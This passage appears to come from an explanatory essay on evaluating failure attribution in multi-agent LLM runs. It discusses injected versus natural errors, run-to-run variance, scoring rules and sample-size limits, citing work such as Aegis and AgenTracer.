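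| 3 | Coder | Changes `>= 14` to `>= 13` |
| 4 | Tester | Tries London bookings with 10 and 20 days left and approves the change |

Correcting step 2 would probably have saved the run, because the coder would have known about the time zone. A better repair at step 3 would also have saved it, and a better test at step 4 might have too, by sending the work back to the coder. But the right answer under the definition is step 2, so a model that picks the tester's step gets no credit.

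Finding the decisive step in a natural failure also takes a lot of work. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that software can often collect failed runs, but experts have to mark the step that caused the failure. The experts usually have only the log, so they must judge what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

Injection makes it much easier to identify which step caused a run to fail. The evaluator starts with a successful run, replaces one correct step with a mistake and lets the agents continue. If they fail, the evaluator knows which step changed, and the original run shows that the correct step can lead to success. *Aegis* (2025) describes a system that generates errors automatically. It labels each run with every agent at fault and the kinds of error each one made, so a run can have more than one right answer.

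Even this label can be wrong, because agents don't behave the same way every time. Suppose agents fail in 60% of runs after the mistake and in 20% of runs that continue from the same point without it. If the mistake never helps, up to a third of the failures after it would have happened anyway, perhaps because of an error at a later step. To estimate how common this is, the evaluator can continue the run several times from both the original step and the altered one.

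An inserted mistake may also be easier to spot than a natural one. If the searcher has just printed the line of `rules.py` that computes today's date in UTC, and the evaluator changes only the searcher's next sentence, the mistake contradicts the text just above it. A model could find it by looking for contradictions, without understanding why the run failed. In a natural failure, the searcher may never have opened the relevant file, and every later step may be consistent with its wrong assumption.

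To test the level claim, an evaluator could compare how often the same model names the right step in logs with injected errors and in logs with natural ones. The scoring must also be comparable. If natural runs contain several decisive errors and only the earliest counts, models will score lower on them even if they recognise mistakes equally well. Accepting any decisive step as correct would show how much of the gap comes from this rule.

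Small sets of natural failures also make it hard to rank models. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses 184 failed runs that two agent systems produced with GPT-4o. If a model names the right step in half of them, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. A difference of a few points between two models could easily be due to chance, whatever their order on a much larger injected set.

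For comparison, the same paper runs AgenTracer, a model trained on 2,500 failed runs with marked steps, on the 184 runs. Scoring such a model on runs from another source is better than scoring it only on more of its training material. But this doesn't test the improvement claim, which would require scoring a model on both injected and natural failures before and after training it on inserted mistakes.
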